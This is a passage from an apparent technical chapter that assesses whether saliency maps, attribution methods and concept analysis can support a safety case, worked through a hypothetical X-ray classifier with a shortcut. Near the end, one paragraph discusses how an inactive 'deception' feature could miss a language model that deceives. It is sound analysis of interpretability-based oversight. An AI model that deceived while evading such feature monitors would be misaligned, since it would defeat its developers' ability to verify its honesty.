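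So a score of zero from SHAP or Integrated Gradients does not guarantee that the output is insensitive to the feature. A safety case that relies on that inference needs some further fact about the network. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce models as awkward as B. The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient, which reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. Nor does it apply when the baseline is a single image and the question is about changing the input all the way to that image, as when an engineer asks what happens if the marker disappears altogether. The toy classifier shows that attributions can still be wrong on that question, since erasing the marker lowered the output by 0.5, not by 0.8 or 0.75.

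Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks avoid the worst case by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict how the output would respond as single features moved by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image results apply less directly to the X-ray company, because the features were individual pixels and an assessor wants to know about a whole marker.

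Their alternative is to repeatedly change the feature and rerun the network. If the values that reveal a dependence make up a tenth of the feature's range, 22 random trials have a 90% chance of hitting one. For ten pixels together, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms, if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for an engineer who already suspects the marker but not for one who would have to search the entire image.

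### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

If a saliency map shows what a trained network relies on, the map should change when the training is undone or corrupted. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and redrew the map at each stage. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. That network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

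The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the ranking of pixels by signed score lost all correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers were random. The weights determined which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, and a heat map that shows only the size of each score does not show this.

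Two replies disputed the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Guided Backprop passed the test on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how the researcher randomises the weights.

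These replies weaken the case for banning Guided Backprop everywhere, but they do not make passing the test stronger evidence for a method. A method can pass because its maps depend on the weights in some way, even if they do not correctly show what the model relies on. The company could still run the test on its own network and scans, and drop any method that fails there.

### The horse and the photographer's tag

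The best-known success of saliency maps comes from PASCAL VOC, a public set of photographs used in an image-recognition competition. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses well, using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through a model and divides it among the inputs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and the classifier gave the tag more weight than the horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and competitors overlooked the tags for years, although a heat map for a single test image could have exposed the fault.

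Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis to reduce the work of reviewing maps one by one. It computes maps for a whole dataset, shrinks them and groups similar ones into clusters. A person then inspects the unusual clusters, such as one made up of maps that highlight a tag appearing in the same place in many pictures.

The heat map led the researchers to suspect that the classifier relied on the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts that the classifier failed when they removed the tag, which confirmed the suspicion.

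Researchers have since reproduced the effect with shortcuts they planted themselves. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks that learned to tell horses from zebras while a growing share of the training images carried a watermark. With the watermark on 25% of training images, it changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, but it already ranked between second and third among 12 image segments by LRP scores averaged over many pictures. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a white square to the corner of pictures of cars. On marked images, the hottest point fell on the square 96% of the time for the network's gradient map and every time for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, Grad-CAM still pointed to the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient map.

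However, a saliency map that highlights a mark is weak evidence that the network relies on it if the method would have highlighted the mark for any network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested for this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on pictures in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, others on pictures in which half of each had it, and others on pictures with no watermarks. The networks in the 80/20 group did learn the shortcut, as their area under the ROC curve dropped from 0.92 on similar test pictures to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

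The researchers then drew maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. When a test picture had a watermark, the watermarked area got about twice the average score, whichever group the network belonged to. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's score, while whether the network came from the 80/20 or the 50/50 group explained 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to salience, meaning how much something stands out in the picture.

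The watermark scored highest in the maps of networks trained without it, but this is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. Those networks' area under the curve fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on the 80/20 pictures, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a faithful map should have shown that. The 50/50 networks are a better control because they performed almost equally well on all three kinds of test picture, yet their maps highlighted the watermark nearly as strongly as those of the networks that had learned the shortcut.

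The experiment was limited to one type of network, left out Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, and analysed only the size of each score, not its sign. The 2018 tests had found that, for Integrated Gradients, much of the information about the weights is in the sign. Still, most people read maps much as the researchers did. If Clark and colleagues are right, such a map would flag a bright metal letter on the X-rays even if the network ignored it, and might miss a scanner's faint grain even if the network relied on nothing else. The horse tag was an easy case because the shortcut was also a conspicuous object.

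### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The X-ray company knows about its marker, but a safety case also has to cover shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can detect such shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched the output to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

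They compared maps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one and anything above 0.75 a strong one. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. These are the results for the text tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
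|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network with sound network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

If the reviewer knows about the tag and looks at tagged images, the maps highlight it. But they highlight it almost as strongly for a network that does not use the tag, as in the watermark experiment. The false alarms were worse for dog breeds, where sound networks scored between 0.73 and 0.81.

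The bottom row describes a reviewer who does not know about the tag and sees only images without it. Guided Backprop produces nearly the same maps for the defective network as for the sound one. The other methods produce considerably different maps, but in practice the reviewer has no sound network for comparison, and the maps cannot highlight a tag that is absent from the images. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag. It was difficult to spot with every method, even for someone who knew what to look for. In a trial with 200 participants, those who had not been told about the shortcut did not conclusively reject the defective dog classifier with any type of explanation.

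*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. It measures how far explanations for shortcut networks diverge from those for sound ones. This is a fair test of whether the maps contain any trace of the shortcut, but it again assumes that the tester has both kinds of network.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from their results that, to confirm that a network uses a visible shortcut, an engineer should compute attributions on images that contain the shortcut, for the class the shortcut favours. If the X-ray company followed this advice, it would list the shortcuts it suspects, collect or make scans that show each one, and file the list with the maps. The assessor could then see which shortcuts the maps had any chance of exposing.

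### When two methods disagree

Engineers often run several methods on the same input and get different answers. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule to resolve the disagreement, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

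The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. They disagreed about the toy classifier because the gradient measures the effect of small changes, Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline, and the Shapley value averages over orders. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that the field has never agreed on what question a saliency map should answer. For example, fur texture may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat". Users often want such a comparison between two classes, but most methods, and most tests of methods, consider one class at a time.

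Saliency maps are weaker evidence in a safety case when the company can choose which ones to file. The weaker method from the earlier calculation gave a clean map for 95% of sound networks and 70% of networks with a shortcut. If a company has three such methods with independent errors and files whichever map comes out clean, it will find a clean map for 97% of shortcut networks and practically all sound ones. An assessor who initially put the probability of a shortcut at 20% should still put it at 19.6% after seeing the map. The company can avoid this problem by naming the method, the baseline and the class before it draws any maps, or by filing the maps from every method it tried. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so an assessor has reason to ask who produced them and how.

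### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers usually measure a saliency map's faithfulness by changing pixels in the order the map ranks them and recording the model's output. A deletion test blanks out pixels from most to least important. A good map makes the output fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the output rise quickly and gives a large area.

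On the toy scan, deleting the marker first takes the output from 1 to 0.5 to 0, and the area under the curve is 0.5. Deleting cloudiness first gives 1, 1 and 0, and an area of 0.75. The test favours the smaller area, so it favours ranking the marker first, as both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values did. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that scoring maps by whether they fall on the labelled object would be less fair, because a faithful map scores badly if the model relies on the background.

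The deletion test blanks out pixels, which creates images unlike those the network was trained on. If the output falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the unfamiliar black patch. The tester must also choose what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods with several replacements, including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement.

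They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the test favours methods that compute that product, as Integrated Gradients does with a zero baseline. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output by an amount that depends on the weight but not on the feature's value, so the test favours the plain gradient. Neither way of changing the feature is the correct one.

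The insertion test gave a more consistent ranking, but Picard and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the test. It accumulated 80% of its score on images far from the training data, so a method scored well mostly by quickly bringing the images closer to that data. None of the usual fillings both removed the information and kept the images realistic. The team's own filling, which it generates separately for each network, improves this trade-off.

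*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists more choices that change the result, such as the size of the patches and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or of the correct one. It also describes a stricter test from earlier work, in which researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from all the images and retrain the network. In that test, several methods did little better than a random ranking. However, the retrained network is not the one the safety case is about.

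Tests based on the model's error don't distinguish suppressors from signs of disease. In the example with two measurements, dropping x₂ lets the noise back in and increases the error, so such a test correctly confirms that x₂ is important to the model, but a reviewer could still mistake x₂ for a sign of disease. Developers can also optimize for the score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that searches for the ranking with the best insertion and deletion curves. When a map is produced this way, a high score on those curves is not independent evidence that the map is faithful.

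*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires a map to beat the best trivial alternative by a margin, with an interval around the estimate, and under more than one kind of perturbation. When the researchers applied this standard to detectors of AI-edited pictures, no method passed on a detector that called 96 of 100 edited frames real, but most of the same methods passed on the detector they eventually selected. An engineer therefore has to test whether Grad-CAM is faithful on the network that will go into service, and cannot rely on a published ranking.

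### Benchmarks with known answers

The most direct way to check a saliency map is to compare it with a known right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of right answer. One lists the features that determine the label in the data. The other lists the features that influence this particular model, including any shortcut it has learned, and only a benchmark that uses this second list tests faithfulness.

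*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) approximates a ground truth for what a model relies on by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds carry no information about the shape, so the paper assumes that a successful network must be using the shape itself. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this assumption by testing methods on handmade models whose true attributions can be worked out. However, a handmade model may not resemble a trained one.

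Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure what trained networks rely on. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. To find out how much the wings matter, they remove the wings, fill in the background behind them and record how far the output falls. The main objection to deletion tests is that they produce inputs unlike the training data. That objection does not apply here, because the training images include birds with missing parts, so removing the wings does not produce an unfamiliar kind of input. They also convert the birds to silhouettes and to one-dimensional traces of the outline, and add a set of numerical tables. Across these datasets they test nine methods, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient, and find significant limitations in current techniques.

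Even this answer depends on the question asked. If a network can recognise a bird by its beak or its tail alone, removing either part changes nothing, so both get a true importance of zero even though the network uses both. Likewise, a network that relied equally on two markers, either of which was enough, would pass a test that removed one at a time. Clark and colleagues warn that benchmarks can also make the methods look better than they are when the feature that matters is the most conspicuous thing in the picture. The benchmarks that use bold shapes and white squares may both have this fault.

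*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but considers it insufficient on its own for explaining a model's internal computation. A company that wants to use attribution for more than the recommended purposes could run the planted-shortcut test suggested earlier, with some marks as bright as a metal letter and others as faint as a scanner's grain, and count the misses separately for each kind. To measure false alarms, it would also need control copies of the network, trained on scans in which the same marks appear equally often on sick and healthy patients.

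## Can concept analysis show that a network uses the right features?

A heat map over the lungs doesn't show whether the network used cloudy tissue or the scanner's grain. Concept analysis looks for a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to a property such as cloudiness. If it finds one, the X-ray company can try to support G3, the claim that the output depends on the lungs, with a statement about cloudiness rather than a region of the image.

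### Training a concept vector

The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The analyst collects a set of images that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random images. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images. A simpler variant calculates v by subtracting the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images.

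The next step measures how the output responds to a move in that direction. For a scan x, let a(x) be the activations in the chosen layer and h the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for "pneumonia". The sensitivity of the scan is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which S(x) is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that the concept almost always raises the class score, and a TCAV score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

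Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average 5 and 4 on scans with cloudy tissue, and 2 and 0 on random scans. The difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of 1. Here are the sensitivities for four scans of patients with pneumonia:

| Scan | Gradient of the output | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.38 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.36 | Yes |
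| 3 | (0.4, −0.5) | −0.16 | No |
| 4 | (−0.4, 0.31) | 0.008 | Yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Scan 4 counts as much as scan 1, although its sensitivity is almost 50 times smaller.

Even a random set of images yields a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep a concept only if a statistical test finds that its average score differs from 0.5. The test rejected some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras. But with 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would pass easily, so passing shows that an effect is consistent but gives little information about its size.

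Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they could roughly tell which features a network used. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had relied on the text. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers this varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. When 50 people looked at saliency maps for two of the networks, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

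This is good evidence that TCAV can, in a favourable setting, detect which concepts a network uses. The researchers knew that the network had to be using the picture or the caption, and they could make clean examples of each.

### A place in the safety case

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), who both worked at the car parts supplier Continental, proposed a GSN template with a specific role for concept analysis. They consider the methods recommended in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, insufficient for neural networks.

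One goal in the template is that the probability of a systematic fault in the network is low. A systematic fault is one that recurs whenever the same conditions do, as the marker rule would fail on every scan at hospital C. Three goals support this one: the network performs safely on a representative test set, it is robust to relevant disturbances of the input, and "correct concepts and relations are used". Schwalbe and Schels count a concept as correct if experts judge it beneficial or necessary for the task. They divide the goal about concepts and relations as follows:

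| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network uses essential concepts | Concept analysis and enforcement; feature visualisation; attribution analysis |
| The network's reasoning includes domain knowledge | Rule enforcement; formal verification |
| Rules extracted from the network are sensible | Local and global rule extraction |

The second and third rows together support the claim that the network "applies sensible reasoning". Feature visualisation finds or generates images that strongly activate some part of the network. Enforcement trains the network further so that it represents a chosen concept or obeys a chosen rule. Formal verification proves mathematically that the network obeys a rule, so the engineer needs terms in which to state the rule. Nobody can write "a 30 sign contains a 3" as a condition on pixels, but an engineer could write it as a condition on an internal output that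 indicates a 3. The same approach could cover rules about body parts for pedestrian detectors.

To test whether such internal outputs exist, Schwalbe and Schels trained a small network to 98.2% accuracy on 15 classes of German traffic signs, five of which were speed limits. They reasoned that a network needs to distinguish digits to read a speed limit, so they looked for digits in the activations of its third convolutional block. Their concept model examined a window of 3 × 4 cells at a time and indicated whether the window was centred on the digit. The window had to be large enough to cover the whole digit, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same.

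They scored the result by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover together. A perfect match scores 1. For the digit "3", their best training set-up averaged 0.473 over ten runs. At that score, two regions of equal size would share about 64% of their area.

The score supports the modest claim that this layer contains information about where a 3 appears. It is weaker evidence about how well the network represents digits, because the result depended heavily on how the researchers trained the concept model. With the same traffic-sign classifier and an otherwise identical set-up, the score was only 0.094 when they did not first train the concept vector on a balanced set of examples. A low score may therefore mean that the search for the concept was poor rather than that the network lacks it. The reported scores also cover only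 one digit, whereas the sub-claim covers all essential concepts.

The larger gap is that Schwalbe and Schels measured whether they could read the digit out of the network but did not test whether its classification depended on the digit. They mention that a derivative along the concept vector could measure the concept's contribution to the decision, but they did not include this measurement in their experiment, which they describe as a minimal demonstration of feasibility. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, later extended the search to body parts in larger networks, again measuring how well the concepts could be read out.

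### From presence to use

Suppose a layer in the X-ray network has two activations, m for the marker and c for cloudiness, and the network's output is m. An analyst can read cloudiness from this layer with perfect accuracy, but the output doesn't depend on it. A safety case that cited this result to show that "the network uses essential concepts" would be wrong, even though the result is accurate.

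In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) defines the field by questions about representation, such as whether and how well a layer encodes a concept. The accuracy of the concept model is a measure of how well the layer encodes it. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding a concept from using it, and they assess use with the sensitivity S(x). In the two-activation example, the correct vector for cloudiness is (0, 1) and the gradient is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is correctly zero on every scan. But the TCAV score is also 0, the same as for a concept that always counts against pneumonia, so an assessor needs to see the sensitivities as well as the score.

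A sensitivity can also be positive for the wrong reason. Suppose the company takes all its examples of cloudy tissue from hospital A, where every scan has a marker, and its random examples from hospital B. The concept vector then points partly towards the marker. If the vector is (0.71, 0.71), the sensitivity is 0.71 on every scan and the TCAV score for "cloudiness" is 1, the maximum. The output depends on that direction only because the direction includes the marker, which is the shortcut that the concept was supposed to rule out.

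Changing the input gives a more direct test. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses image and language models to find candidate concepts and locate them in each picture. It then blanks out a concept's region and measures the relative fall in the probability of the class. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, gives the concept a weight of one third. This measures a change in the network's actual output but, as in deletion tests, the blank patch may itself disturb the network. Blanking out the lungs would also remove both the cloudy tissue and the scanner's grain. To separate their effects, the company would need scans in which only one of them changes.

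### The examples decide what the vector means

The choice of examples matters even without an obvious marker. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) analysed one scene-recognition network using two public collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one vector on each collection and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1, so the two vectors for a concept were on average almost unrelated, although they separated images of the concept from other images reasonably well.

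A second method in the study labelled individual neurons with concepts, and 60 of the 123 neurons received very different labels from the two collections. One neuron was labelled as detecting pool tables when the method used ADE20k and horses when it used Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused the disagreement; dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend using examples whose distribution resembles that of the network's training data.

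That advice creates a problem for the X-ray company, because examples that resemble the training data will also reproduce its patterns, including a marker on most of the scans with pneumonia. The company would do better to use examples that match the training data in general appearance but in which cloudiness and the marker occur independently, and then to repeat the analysis with scans from hospital C.

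Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examine three further reasons why a vector may not mean what its label says:

- A vector found in one layer may have a different effect on the network from a vector for the same concept in another layer.
- A vector may be entangled, so that a vector for "striped" also represents "red".
- A vector may depend on position and represent stripes on the right of the image, for example, instead of stripes in general.

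Nicolson and colleagues built a set of artificial images, called Elements, to control how colours, shapes and textures related to the classes. Each of the three problems could make TCAV scores misleading. In a case study on skin cancer, entangled concepts made the results uninterpretable, and the choice of images without the concept could substantially change what a vector meant. They recommend using concept vectors more carefully, by testing several layers, checking whether vectors for related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting how a vector varies across the image. They also make use of the third problem by training separate vectors for different positions, to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears.

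The way the analyst computes the vector can also introduce error. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that a classifier trained to separate two sets of activations also picks up signals unrelated to the concept. In the earlier suppressor example, where x₁ was the signal plus noise and x₂ the noise alone, the best classifier for the signal has the direction (1, −1), but a change in the signal moves the activations only along (1, 0). A network whose output was −x₂ would have a positive sensitivity along the classifier's direction, even though it responded only to noise. Pahde and colleagues propose vectors based on how the activations vary with the concept. Subtracting average activations, as in the four-scan example, also gives the correct direction here.

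### Scores that change from run to run

Two analysts using the same concept images can get different scores if they draw different random images for comparison. In the four-scan example, suppose a second draw changes the vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.62, 0.78). The sensitivity of scan 4 falls from 0.008 to −0.006, which lowers the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.5. Cloudiness now appears to have no consistent effect, although the first score suggested that it mattered.

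Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed this problem mathematically and tested it on images, tables, text, and models that combine images and text. Using ten times as many random images reduces the variance of the vectors by a factor of about ten. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and those close to zero keep switching sign however precise the vector becomes. Like Kim and colleagues before them, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores. Their analysis shows that the variance then falls in proportion to the number of runs.

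Schnoor and colleagues dispute that advice. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function that gives a sensitivity near zero a value near one half, so scan 4 no longer counts as much as scan 1. If the function is Φ(10S), which is moderately steep, the score in the example changes only from 0.65 to 0.64 between the two draws. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under their statistical assumptions, one vector trained on all the images can match the average result of several runs with no more variance.

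Either remedy would make the company's results easier for an assessor to reproduce, but neither would help if the examples were biased. If the cloudy scans came from hospital A, 500 runs would all produce vectors that point towards the marker.

### Building the concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model forces the network to use its concepts, so the question of whether it uses them does not arise. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a network with two parts. The first, g, converts an image x into a short list of concept values, such as the narrowing of a joint or the presence of a bone spur. The second, f, calculates the output from that list alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Developers can train the parts separately, one after the other, or together. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer.

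On X-rays of arthritic knees, with ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The jointly trained version had a typical error of 0.418 in grading severity, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. In classifying pictures of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes, the jointly trained version got 19.9% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%. Training the two parts separately raised the error to 24.0%. The design also lets people correct the concept values. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change that value and the model will recalculate the grade.

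This gives a safety engineer a much stronger link between concept and output than a vector found after training does, but the link between image and concept remains uncertain. The first part of the network could set "cloudy lungs" to 1 whenever it detects the marker. If cloudiness and the marker nearly always occur together in the test data, the concept will appear accurate. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a skewed validation set can hide such correlations. The company would therefore have to repeat the whole argument for G3 for each concept.

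The values in the bottleneck can also carry more than their labels suggest. Suppose the first part assigns these values for "cloudy":

| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lungs | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Clear lungs | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is correct on every scan. But the second part of the network receives the exact values, and it can learn that 0.9 and 0.2 indicate a marker. The output could then match the marker perfectly, even though this is the only concept in the bottleneck.

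Researchers call this information leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates it with models that reach high accuracy on the final task even though their concepts are uninformative. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information about the final label that is in the exact values but not in the yes-or-no concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one response, which is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Rounding the values in the table would remove the marker completely.

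Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that a strict bottleneck is often impractical because people can rarely list every concept a task needs. If the list omits one, the model must either lose accuracy or get the missing information some other way. He calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information while keeping the information about each listed concept in a known place, so that correcting the concept still works.

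His main example uses the bird pictures with only 22 concepts. A strict model, which had no leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A leaky model, which had the same concepts and 500 additional unlabelled activations, identified 73.3% and also responded better when people corrected its concepts. On average, about 4.3 of the strict model's five most heavily weighted concepts for each species were also among the leaky model's top five activations. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared almost the same number, 4.5 of the five.

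This is a good reply to the charge that leakage necessarily makes a model ignore its concepts, but it is less useful for a safety case. The difference of almost 26 percentage points in accuracy shows that the unlabelled activations matter a great deal in combination, even if few of them rank among the top five individually, and they could encode a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about shortcuts are legitimate but does not try to refute them, because they apply to neural networks in general. An engineer could use this evidence to claim that such a model uses the listed concepts, but not that it uses only those concepts.

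### Searching for concepts that nobody listed

TCAV tests only the concepts an analyst thinks of, so it would miss the monitoring leads at hospital C if nobody suspected them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) starts from the network's components instead. For each neuron, the system collects the image patches that activate it most strongly. A separate model that relates images to text, such as CLIP, turns those patches into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The analyst can then search the neurons with a text query such as "watermark". Relevance scores estimate how much each neuron contributes to a given output.

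For an audit, the analyst lists valid and spurious concepts, and the system compares every neuron with both lists. A person needs to inspect the neurons that match neither list, and these may reveal something unexpected. Dreyer and colleagues examined a standard image classifier's "ox" class and found neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people alongside those for horns and fur. To test whether the network relied on the spurious features, they used generated pictures that contained them but no ox. When a picture combined all three spurious features, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. In all 26 other classes they audited, the network relied on some spurious or background feature.

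Their medical example is a network that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. They searched it for the signs that dermatologists use, including asymmetry, ragged borders and a blue-white veil, and for artefacts known from earlier studies. The network had neurons for several of the valid signs. It also had neurons for red skin and blue plasters, which counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and for rulers, which counted slightly more towards melanoma than against it.

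Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they removed the 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer. In the other, they removed images with artefacts from the training data and retrained the network with artefacts pasted onto images at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. Retraining also greatly reduced the effect of adding artefacts to the test images, but the network without the 40 neurons remained highly sensitive to them, and a red tint still reduced its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%.

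A clean audit can miss a shortcut, as the failed repair shows. After the removal, a search of that layer for the labelled neurons would have found nothing, yet the test with altered images showed that the output still depended on skin colour. Presumably other neurons carried the same information without matching the labels. The company would therefore need a similar test for each shortcut on its list. It would also have to show that the labelling model understands chest X-rays, because the audit relies on that model's labels. For the melanoma audit, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

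Part of the difficulty is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations, a, as a combination of a few directions from a long list. In the basic version, it calculates feature strengths s = max(0, Wa + b), rebuilds the activations as â = Ds + d, and trains to minimise

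|a − â|² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second keeps most feature strengths at zero, so that each feature is more likely to represent one idea. The analyst names the features afterwards, usually from the inputs that activate them most. Dreyer and colleagues point out that their search would work on these features as well as on neurons. But a sparse autoencoder rarely rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the features leave out whatever it loses. They could miss a scanner's grain if it affects the activations only slightly.

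Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders on language models, where they can also test whether the model uses a feature by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work in which steering produced targeted changes in behaviour, and regards steering as a form of benign leakage because the concept has a known location. A language-model developer citing internal features in a safety report would face the same questions as the X-ray company. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" stays inactive throughout the developer's tests. This would be evidence of honesty only if the feature reliably became active when the developer induced the model to deceive, including in ways unlike the examples used to label it. Steering could show that the feature influences deceptive answers, but the model might still produce them without it, as the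 melanoma network still responded to red skin after losing its "red skin" neurons.

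## Can a simpler surrogate model speak for the real one?

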